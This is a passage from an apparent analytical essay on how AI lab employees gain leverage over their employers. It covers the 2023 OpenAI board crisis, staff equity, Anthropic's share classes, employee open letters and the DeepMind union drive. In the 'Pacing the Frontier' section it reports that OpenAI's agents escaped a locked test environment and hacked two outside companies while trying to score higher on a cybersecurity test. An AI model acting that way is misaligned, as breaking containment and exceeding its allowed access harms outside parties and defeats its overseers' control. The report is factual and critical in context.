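### Why the board gave way

None of these motives explains why the directors settled. They had no shares to protect, and at least one had told the executives that destroying OpenAI could serve its mission. They must have had another reason to think losing the staff would be worse than bringing Altman back.

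The employees' bargaining power came partly from their scarcity. Rival companies tried to recruit them all weekend. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Murati urged Nadella to make a statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind and Musk's new company, xAI. Nadella testified that "the worst outcome" would have been for these people to leave for Microsoft's competitors.

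But scarcity alone had not been enough. By Sunday the directors had heard the executives' ultimatum, and many employees were talking of resigning, but the directors still appointed Shear. Tuesday's deal came after Microsoft had publicly offered employees an alternative and 747 people had signed a letter that relied on that offer.

Microsoft's offer raised W, the staff's outside option in the earlier bargaining formula. A hypothetical employee has shares worth $10 million at the tender price. If Shear stays and the sale collapses, the shares might be worth $4 million. If the employee leaves for a rival, the shares might become worthless, while the new job is worth $3 million more than having none. W is then $3 million, staying is worth $4 million, and a threat to leave is not believable. If Microsoft replaces the lost shares, W rises to about $10 million, and leaving is clearly better than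 staying under Shear.

Microsoft seems to have planned for a mass move of OpenAI staff. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that the company had estimated that taking in the team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. The letter mentions only "positions", so its signers may not have known how much of their equity Microsoft would replace. It is also uncertain whether Microsoft would have hired all of them, since Nadella testified that doing so was "definitely not my preferred thing". Still, the offer gave the staff one place to go together, whereas Anthropic, less than half OpenAI's size, could hardly have absorbed 700 people.

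The offer probably also lowered F, the board's fallback. F was already small financially, because the 23 people who had not signed could not have run OpenAI for long. But the directors were supposed to judge by the mission, and if the staff had scattered, a director who thought OpenAI was being run dangerously might have accepted that. With Microsoft's offer, the same people would continue the same work under the same leader at a company the nonprofit did not control. Microsoft also already had rights to OpenAI's technology. If the directors had refused to settle, they would have lost their influence without stopping anything they worried about. This is an inference from their position, but it would explain why they made a deal even though they reportedly did not care if everyone quit.

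Microsoft had power over OpenAI independent of the employees, because it supplied the company's money and computing. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had worked for Musk, recalled Nadella describing Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. Investors were meanwhile exploring legal action against the board. The directors might have given in to these pressures even if far fewer employees had signed the letter.

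Still, Microsoft's leverage was connected to the employees'. It was ready to spend $25 billion on 770 people because they were so hard to replace. Most plausibly, its offer let them leave without losing much, and their signatures showed the directors that almost all of them might do so. Shares, fear and pressure explain why nearly everyone signed.

The case shows that formal authority is not enough, since a board with a clear legal right to fire its chief executive had to take him back within five days. The pressures on the board all pushed in the same direction, so it is unclear which of them was necessary. Employees never had to carry out their threat to leave, so no one knows whether 700 people would have left or far fewer.

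### Would the threat have worked against Altman?

If the board had kept Altman and the employees had threatened to leave unless he resigned or cancelled an important product, their skills would have been just as scarce, but almost everything else about their situation would have been different.

Microsoft would have had little reason to help, because it had offered the staff jobs to protect its supply of technology. It would not have spent $25 billion to support people who were interrupting that supply. In the earlier example, the employee's shares are worth $10 million if the company carries on as planned, and W is $3 million without Microsoft's help, so a threat to leave would put $7 million at risk. Only employees who cared more about the issue than about that $7 million would have meant the threat. The tender offer would have discouraged employees from signing, although it encouraged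 them to sign in November 2023.

Unanimity would have been unlikely too. Some employees would have agreed with Altman, and others would have waited to see whether the letter gathered support. The reasoning that brought in the last 240 signatures would have worked against the letter, because someone who expects most colleagues to stay has a good reason to stay too. Managers could also have encouraged people to stay by offering retention bonuses or private promises to those they most needed.

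They could also have punished the organisers. In 2023 the chief technology officer was the first to sign, and Altman knew about the letter before the board received it. People who oppose the executives lack that protection. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI fired the three in October 2026, it accused them of a "breach of trust", while they said that it had put corporate interests before safety. Sutskever had feared a similar response, so he sent his memo only to the outside directors. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

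The firing itself is the closest thing to a real test. It began with complaints from Sutskever and Murati, two of OpenAI's most senior technical people. They had far more standing than an ordinary engineer, and a sympathetic board with the legal power to act. But they had not organised support among the staff, and within days both were asking for Altman's return. This suggests that moving against him was hard, although a board that had prepared better and explained its reasons might have kept more employees on its side.

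Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, reported a later dispute in which employees prevailed over one of the company's leaders. Making one executive retreat costs investors much less than removing the chief executive or giving up a major product. A threat against Altman and the investors might have won a concession that small. It would probably have failed to win one that greatly reduced the company's value, unless another employer had been willing to hire nearly everyone and compensate them for their shares.

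Almost every OpenAI employee signed the November 2023 letter, which invoked the company's mission. Together they saved its leadership, but they gained no formal means of influencing what the company did next, and their coalition did not become a lasting organisation. In May 2024 Sutskever left, and OpenAI soon disbanded the team he had helped lead, which worked on the safety of future models.

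## Employees as owners

Many of the OpenAI employees who threatened to quit in November 2023 owned part of the company. Lab employees' shares have since become far more valuable. Some employees now have enough money to resign whenever they like, while others have a reason to stay quiet until they can next sell shares. Shares could also keep their value after a lab stops needing the employees who hold them, so it matters how much control the shares give those employees.

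### How labs pay staff in equity

Equity means shares, options or similar claims on a company's value. An option is the right to buy a share at a price the company sets on the day it grants the option. An employee with options on 10,000 shares at $10 each gains $730,000 if the shares reach $83, and nothing if they stay below $10. Options usually expire a few months after an employee leaves, so someone who leaves a private company may have to pay for the shares, and perhaps pay tax on the paper gain, before they can sell them.

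A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a free share once certain conditions are met. Usually the employee must stay for a set period, and at private companies the company must often also go public or be sold. A unit still has some value after the share price falls, whereas an option can become worthless.

For several years OpenAI gave staff profit participation units instead of stock, because its for-profit arm capped the returns that investors and employees could receive. The units entitled staff to a share of future profits. In practice a unit was worth whatever investors would pay for it, much like a share. OpenAI moved to ordinary stock when it restructured in October 2025.

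Most grants vest (become the employee's property) over several years. A researcher who receives $4 million of stock that vests evenly over four years and resigns after 18 months keeps $1.5 million and gives up $2.5 million. If the share price has risen tenfold since the grant, the unvested part is worth $25 million, and a rival has to offer roughly that much extra to make leaving worthwhile. In the earlier bargaining formula, this forfeited stock is subtracted from W, the outside option. Staff at a lab whose value is rising quickly therefore become more expensive to poach, even without new grants.

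### Selling the shares

Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because the company usually controls who may sell and when. Most sales happen through tender offers like the one Thrive planned in 2023, though the company can also be the buyer. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) describes an offer that OpenAI arranged with the Japanese investor SoftBank, which would buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share. Only people who had received their equity more than two years earlier could take part, and each could sell at most $10 million. About 400 current and former employees qualified at a company with more than 2,000 staff, so most of the workforce could not take part.

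Former employees got worse terms than current ones. The eligible stock was worth about $2 billion, $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to buy. OpenAI promised current employees that they could sell their full $10 million even if too many people wanted to sell, but promised former employees only $2 million. According to Goldman, earlier offers had been harsher and had penalised former employees who joined competitors. OpenAI loosened those rules in 2024 after criticism. By deciding who could sell, it had been able to reward loyalty even with shares that people already owned.

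Employee share sales grew quickly. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of nearly $11 million each.

Once a company goes public, employees can sell their stock to anyone, though usually only after a lock-up, a period in which insiders agree not to sell. Before Anthropic went public in November 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual. Under the staged lock-up it chose, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026).

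Lock-ups and vesting both make employees wait, but normally only vesting penalizes those who resign. An employee who leaves during a lock-up usually keeps their vested shares and can sell them later, while one who leaves before a grant fully vests loses the rest of it. Going public therefore weakens a lab's hold over its staff, because the lab can no longer exclude former employees from the only opportunity to sell their shares.

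### The sums, and how unevenly staff share them

Fore reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had awarded its employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025. The awards totaled about 46% of the company's revenue. Adjusted for inflation, the average was about six times what Google, previously the closest precedent among large technology start-ups, awarded per employee around the time it went public in 2004. Fore interprets the awards mainly as a way to retain employees, which is consistent with how vesting works.

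At Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share, employees' holdings were worth about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each. The $44 million is not comparable with OpenAI's $1.5 million because it covers everything employees had accumulated, not one year's awards.

The $44 million is a mean, which a few large holdings can pull far above what most people have. Fore cites a CNBC estimate that at least 400 early hires would be worth $100 million or more. The median would be more informative, but no published figure seems to exist. Suppose, hypothetically, that 400 employees hold $250 million each, another 900 hold $80 million each and the remaining 4,000 hold $15 million each. The total is $232 billion and the mean is $44 million, but the median is $15 million. A gap like this is likely because most of Anthropic's staff joined recently, and much of what the newcomers hold has probably not vested.

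Even $15 million is a fortune, but when a colleague asks for signatures on a letter, an early hire with $250 million is in a very different position from a recent recruit whose first grant has not yet vested.

### Shares and dissent

Employees who hold shares lose money when a decision lowers the company's value. Suppose a lab's staff want it to delay a model for further safety testing, and the delay would cut the company's value by 5%. An employee with $10 million in vested shares would lose $500,000. An employee who had already sold 45% of those shares, as Anthropic's two early sale windows allow, would lose $275,000 on the remaining $5.5 million.

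That is still a lot of money, but it is small compared with the shares' usual price swings. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on Anthropic's second day of trading, a Friday, the price fell back to around $83 and then closed at $88.91. An employee who held shares that day saw their value swing by about 7% without any change in the company's safety policy.

The employee would lose the $500,000 only if the delay happened. One more signature on a letter asking for a delay might raise the chance of it by one percentage point, so the expected loss on the signer's own shares is 1% of $500,000, or $5,000. If the same employee has another $4 million that has not vested, and signing brings a 5% risk of dismissal, the expected loss from dismissal is $200,000, forty times as much. Selling 45% of the vested shares would cut the $5,000 to $2,750 but leave the $200,000 unchanged.

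Vested shares mostly affect what employees want their company to do, while unvested shares make them less willing to speak freely about it. Labs can keep employees cautious for as long as they work there by continuing to grant them equity.

But the example leaves out how the sale makes the employee more financially secure. Someone who had $10 million on paper, and perhaps a mortgage, now has $4.5 million in cash before tax and could live on it for decades. The risk of losing unvested stock is still 5%, but it is much easier to bear. In Silver's terms, the sale has increased the employee's labour-market power. It has also made it easier for them to leave and found a rival.

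There is little evidence about which effect is stronger. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that the new wealth would prompt people to leave. Nobody appears to have published a count of departures since then, and a count from the first weeks would not settle much because employees could sell only a tenth of their stock. The months after the 2026 earnings report will be a better test. According to Fore, Anthropic has tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. If it has succeeded, fewer of them will leave just because they can afford to.

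Departures would be ambiguous evidence too. People who have just become rich may retire, start companies or look after their children, and none of that puts pressure on a lab to change course. A rise in open criticism from employees who had sold their shares and stayed would be better evidence that money frees people to object.

Older evidence suggests that equity makes workers less inclined to organise. American technology workers have seldom formed unions, and Steinhorn attributes this partly to good pay and stock options, a practice she traces to Hewlett-Packard in the late 1930s. About 3.7% of American workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to unions, compared with 10% in other industries. This comparison can't separate the effect of shares from that of high salaries or of plentiful jobs elsewhere, which let unhappy programmers leave instead of organising.

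Google DeepMind's staff are an exception, since some of them are now seeking a union. Google pays them in shares of its parent company, Alphabet, whose value depends on advertising and cloud computing as well as AI. If losing a military contract cut Alphabet's value by 0.01%, an employee with $2 million in shares would lose $200. The same contract might account for a noticeable part of a smaller lab's value. DeepMind employees' shares therefore give them little reason to defend any particular contract, although this hardly explains why they object to certain contracts.

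### Equity as discipline

Vesting and restrictions on selling shares encourage loyalty as a side effect of how companies pay. OpenAI went further and used equity to stop former employees from criticising it.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Such an agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism is true and reveals no confidential information. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April, refused and expected to lose equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

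Altman apologised, saying that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company withdrew the threat within days and released most former employees from their promises. But the threat could work without OpenAI taking anyone's equity. A former employee with $2 million in vested units risked losing them by criticising the company, and most people in that position would reasonably have kept quiet.

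DeepMind's non-disparagement clause became public in 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a researcher, resigned over the company's military contracts and published her employment agreement. The clause barred her for life from expressing negative opinions of DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that Liguori looked into other frontier labs' contracts and found none as restrictive. After her campaign, DeepMind began looking at ways to amend the clause for people who had already signed it.

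A lifelong clause in a contract is probably easier to defy than a threat to vested shares. To enforce the clause, DeepMind would have to sue a former researcher for criticising the military use of AI, which would draw far more attention to the criticism. Under OpenAI's terms, a former employee could have lost the shares first and might then have had to sue to recover them.

Both clauses also matter for Hirschman's argument about exit and voice. People who resign can usually still speak to journalists, regulators and former colleagues, but a non-disparagement clause takes away much of that freedom. It also makes critics' resignations less risky for the lab, so threatening to resign becomes less useful to the employees who stay.

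In both episodes, the lab backed down, or began to, after one or two people accepted a personal risk and made the terms public. Employees did not need to threaten to leave en masse in either case, perhaps because the companies gave up so little by withdrawing the terms.

### Who controls Anthropic

Owning shares does not necessarily let employees influence a lab by voting as shareholders, because control of a company can be almost completely separate from ownership. In February 2026 Altman was running OpenAI without owning any of its stock, according to Fore. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic before its listing. He nonetheless shares control of the general shareholder vote with the six other founders.

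Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock, which divide the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, and employees with shares they can sell on the market | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on "certain limited matters" |
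| F | A company belonging to the seven founders, which holds the only share | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | None | Elects four of the seven directors |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three without anyone else's support. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Founders of technology companies often keep this kind of control. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to data cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's arrangement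 is unusual because it requires so little ownership. All seven founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, but each could give away 98% and keep the same say over the Class F vote.

Employees' stock amounts to about 15% of the company at the offer price, slightly more than Amazon's 14.6%. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund together hold about a third of the company's stock, and their shares carry no general votes, which somewhat increases employees' voting weight. But even if all their awards had vested and they all voted together, employees would have perhaps a tenth of the general vote, and the founders, with 50.1%, could always outvote them.

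Employees' votes could count for more in two situations. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share also disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. In either case, a bloc with at least a tenth of the vote could matter in a close contest, but employees would first have to organise one, and every share they sold would make it smaller.

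The trust, rather than the founders, controls the board's majority, and its trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic specifies that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust therefore acts mainly through the directors it picks. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the listing, that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement.

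Class E comes closest to giving employees power as employees, because they get it through their jobs. According to Popular AI, it is used to vote on "specified protections". It cannot put an employee on the board, because the trust and the founders together elect every director. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders need employees' support to overrule the trust, the staff could refuse to give it, or ask for something in return. That gives them leverage only when the founders and the trust are in dispute. Class E would probably be of little use to staff in a dispute with the founders.

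### Workers and shareholders at once

Wright, the theorist of structural and associational power, also used the term "contradictory class location" for an economic position that pulls people in two directions. When he developed the idea in the 1970s, he was thinking mainly of managers, who work for the owners and can lose their jobs but also give orders to other workers. Lab employees with large shareholdings fit the idea for a different reason, since they sell their labour to a company they partly own.

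This makes little difference to most workers with a few shares in a pension fund, because nearly all their income comes from work. It can matter a lot to a lab employee, especially when the company automates their job. Suppose three researchers each receive $2 million a year in salary and new stock. AI then takes over their work, and the savings and faster progress raise the lab's share price by 30%.

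A recent hire with $1 million in shares gains $300,000, less than two months' pay, and is much worse off. Someone with $10 million gains $3 million, or 18 months' pay. An early hire with $100 million gains $30 million, or 15 years' pay, and may already have been considering retirement.

These three might have the same job title and the same views about AI, but automation threatens the recent hire's livelihood and makes the early hire richer. This makes it harder for employees to act together to slow automation. The people with the most shares are often the longest-serving, and probably include many whom the lab would find hardest to replace. If they stay out of the effort because they stand to gain from automation, the threat is much weaker, however many newcomers support it.

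The 30% gain is an assumption. Several labs may automate at about the same time, and competition could then force them to pass most of the savings on to customers. An employee who expected to live on rising shares could lose the job and see the shares fall too. Selling some shares beforehand would be prudent, and is easier at a listed company than at a private one.

If the shares do hold their value, automation would end these employees' power as workers but leave them rich as shareholders. Amodei has suggested, in an essay that Fore quotes, that companies might one day pay people "even long after they are no longer providing economic value". Former researchers could use their money to fund campaigns, charities or new companies, but the lab would have no need to consult them.

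Supplying something a company needs can give more influence over it than owning its shares. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic but has no general vote, so as a shareholder it has less formal say than an employee with one Class A share. But Google also supplies Anthropic with computing power, and Zinner explains that Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers cover when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. There is no sign that any supplier has used these rights to put pressure on Anthropic. Still, if AI took over Anthropic's research, Google could withhold something the company needs, while an employee with $44 million in shares and no work left to do could not.

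## What employees have demanded since 2018 and what they got

As long as labs still need their researchers, the researchers can threaten to withhold their labor, but in most disputes since 2018 they have not done so. They have signed letters, protested and occasionally resigned, and employers have given way in some cases but not others.

| Campaign | Main demand | Who backed it | Did executives agree? | Threat to stop work? | Result |
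|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google leaves a Pentagon drone project | About 4,000 Google staff | No | About a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse and adopted limits on military AI, then dropped the limits in 2025 |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | Google ends a cloud contract with Israel | Dozens of staff at sit-ins | No | Only the sit-ins | Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract |
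| "Right to Warn", 2024 | Protection for staff who raise safety concerns | 13 current and former lab staff | In part | No | California gave some staff legal protection in 2025 |
| Letter to California's attorney general, 2025 | The state stops OpenAI's for-profit plan | More than 30 people, nine of them former OpenAI staff | No | No | OpenAI changed the plan and kept nonprofit control |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Google and OpenAI refuse two military uses of AI | Nearly 1,000 staff of the two companies | In part | No | Both companies signed Pentagon deals |
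| Letter on classified work, 2026 | Google refuses classified military work | More than 600 Google staff | No | No | Google signed the deal |
| DeepMind union drive, 2026 | Recognition, a right to refuse work, an ethics body | Union members at the London office | No | Talk of "research strikes" | Google refused recognition, and staff expect a ballot |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | The US government supports tools for slowing AI | About 1,300 staff of several labs | Yes, and some signed | No | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

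### Google and military work, 2018 to 2024

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. When Google staff learned in 2018 that their company was working on it, about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. That June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Days later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

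Greene had defended the project, so this was a real concession, but it cost Google little. Press reports put the contract's value at no more than $15 million, or about 0.01% of the $137 billion that Google's parent, Alphabet, took in that year. Even the $250 million a year that some managers reportedly hoped for would have been under 0.2%. If the dispute had made it harder to hire machine-learning researchers, Google could easily have lost more than that.

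The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors after the protest, and has reportedly used it to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google quietly removed its own promise from its website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

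By 2024 Google was much less tolerant of protest. Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to Israel under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. In April 2024 employees who wanted Google to end the contract held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California, including one in the office of the head of the cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all. The organisers said that some of those fired had not taken part. Pichai told staff that the office was no place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

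Current and former Google employees told Nolan that cost-cutting, spending on AI and layoffs across the industry had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. That is plausible for most of Google's engineers, who now compete for jobs with thousands of laid-off colleagues, but less so for AI researchers, whose pay was rising at the same time. However, most of the people who signed the Maven letter were not AI researchers, and a campaign that depends on many employees joining gets weaker when ordinary engineers are more afraid of losing their jobs.

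Fear also affects how people protest. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) describes a warning about AI's effects on democracy, jobs and the planet. All the signers withheld their names. Anonymity protects them, but it also prevents Amazon from knowing whether they include anyone it would struggle to replace.

### Appeals to outsiders

In June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The signers complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies and asked for protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling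 for whistle-blower protections*. They also wanted an anonymous way to report risks to a company's board, regulators and independent experts.

Platformer objected that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The confidentiality agreements may partly explain this, but without more details outsiders could not judge how serious the problem was. Most of the signers had already left their companies, so they could not apply pressure by refusing to work. They were more useful to lawmakers, who needed evidence that existing law left lab employees unprotected. The following year, California passed a law covering part of what the signers had asked for.

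People with no leverage over a company can sometimes influence an official who has a lot. In April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged California's attorney general to step in over OpenAI's plan to free its business from its nonprofit's control (Goldman 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Two weeks later OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had decided this after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those officials had been examining the plan for months and many other people had objected to it, so the former employees can claim only some of the credit.

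### The Pentagon letters of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic was resisting pressure from the Pentagon to let it use Claude, the company's AI model, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. The Pentagon could therefore hope to replace Anthropic if either company accepted its terms.

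Google and OpenAI employees responded with an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to allow "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight" (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

Support for the open letter grew quickly. The Decoder counted 175 signers at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI. Engadget soon found more than 450, about half of them named and almost 400 from Google. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by March 10, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put it at almost 1,000.

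Although these numbers are large for a petition, they are small for a threat to leave. By Engadget's count, little more than 1% of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 staff signed the new letter, whereas 97% of staff signed the November 2023 letter. The new letter also did not commit anyone to leave if the companies refused.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. Altman said it preserved both limits, while Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", as Fortune reported. Some Google and OpenAI employees then signed a court brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic's case against the government.

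Google's staff tried again in April, when more than 600 signed a letter opposing a deal for classified work, but Google made the deal anyway. It lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models inside classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Nolan, and xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to similar contracts.

Some senior people at Google had sympathised with the staff. The Decoder reported that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had voiced support for Anthropic's position, and that more than 100 of the company's AI employees wrote to him separately to ask for the same limits. But Dean's sympathy did not determine what the company would do. This suggests that employees need the agreement of whoever makes the decision, and that sympathy from other executives helps them much less.

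The government had also made it far more expensive to refuse. After Anthropic held out, the Pentagon told the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using its products, and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The Next Web reported in October that a federal appeals court had upheld the label by two votes to one and that Anthropic had asked for a rehearing. Google's executives therefore had to consider more than the value of one contract. Suppose the contract was worth $200 million and refusing it would also have endangered $5 billion of sales to companies that work for the military. A petition that might have outweighed a $15 million contract in 2018 would then have had to outweigh $5.2 billion, more than 300 times as much.

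The signers asked Google and OpenAI to stand together because they had seen part of this problem. If every capable lab had refused, the Pentagon would have had no other supplier and could hardly have punished them all. But a pact between the two companies would have left out xAI, which was also willing to sell.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents had been trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and later said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

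One week after the disclosure, employees of several labs published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Their only request was that Washington "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

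Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools the signatories asked for as a means of slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for a pause. An engineer who wants to stop automating AI research now could sign, and so could one who thinks a slowdown will probably never be needed. This must have helped the letter attract signatures, but it also makes the signatures weak evidence of how many people would accept a slowdown at their own lab.

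The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. The signers included Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

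It is therefore hard to call the letter a demand by employees on their employers. It asked the companies for nothing, and a company that helps write a letter is unlikely to find anything unacceptable in it. But by signing it, more than a thousand technical people said publicly that the world may need a way to slow AI down. Mowshowitz considers it the most important open letter in years, partly because so many people at the labs were willing to sign.

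Employees had a good reason to address the government. The labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Suppose two labs each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each lab therefore races, and both get 1. Employees who forced one lab to slow down would mostly be helping its rival, whereas a government could make both slow down, at least within its own borders.

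Employees could in principle do something similar themselves. The signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies, so a joint refusal to work on automating AI research would have affected the main American competitors at the same time. The signers did not threaten to refuse, and the executives among them presumably would not have signed such a threat.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

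Staff at Google DeepMind's London office are trying to build a lasting organisation rather than rely on a single letter. In early May 2026, employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted on whether to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with their union. The union reported that 98% were in favour, but only its members could vote, and Google pointed out that the whole staff had not voted. The CWU and a second union, Unite, then wrote to Google asking to represent at least 1,000 people.

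The campaign grew out of objections to military work. Its supporters want the Israeli and US armed forces to stop using Google's AI, and Google to restore the promise it dropped in 2025. They also want an independent ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. Computer Weekly reported that DeepMind staff in several countries were considering "research strikes", abstaining from work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini.

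A research strike would do damage even more slowly than a full strike, because routine maintenance would continue. Strikers would need to hold out for months, and managers might struggle to distinguish them from researchers who were just making little progress.

One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct, and that it had come from "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that the company would drop them.

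Google declined to recognise the unions on May 19 but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. This opened a window of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). In its statement *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the CWU welcomed the offer of talks and predicted a formal ballot in the coming months.

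Sofia Liguori, a union supporter, published her DeepMind contract when she resigned. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported her departure in October. She told Steinhorn that she could no longer find the motivation to do her daily work. Employees still at DeepMind believe the bad publicity made management more cautious with them.

The unions applied for compulsory recognition on November 12, WIRED reported, to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the tribunal that decides such cases in Britain. New rules that help unions considerably had taken effect less than two weeks earlier. Under the official guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, at least 10% of the workers concerned must be union members before the CAC can accept an application. If the CAC then holds a ballot, the union needs a majority of those who vote. The old rules also required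 at least 40% of all the workers concerned to vote for recognition.

If Steinhorn's count of 1,200 employees is right, the unions would need 120 members to apply. If 500 people voted, 251 could win recognition for everyone. The old rules would have required 480. The CAC can also recognise a union without a ballot if more than half of the workers are members. Supporters hope for a turnout above 50%, because Google could easily dismiss a union that won with the votes of a fifth of the office.

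As of December 1, employees were expecting a vote soon. Steinhorn's account relies on Liguori and anonymous union supporters, so its picture of a "timid" management may be too hopeful. Her sources said that DeepMind had tried to argue that unions were undemocratic. They also said that its personnel department worries about people leaving and that the company has not laid anyone off in years, both of which would suggest that employees have leverage. The supporters want to organise before Google can claim that AI could replace researchers too.

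An application for union recognition may well fail. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at one Apple shop in Cambridge, and more than a year later the Central Arbitration Committee ruled that it was not entitled to recognition (*Recognition Decision*, 2026). A union that loses a ballot also cannot apply again for the same group of workers for three years.

Other unions are recruiting too. In November Google agreed to let the union Prospect recruit in its British offices, including the one at King's Cross in London (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). A new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces, so Google's staff did not have to threaten anything to get this access.

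### What a recognised union could bargain over

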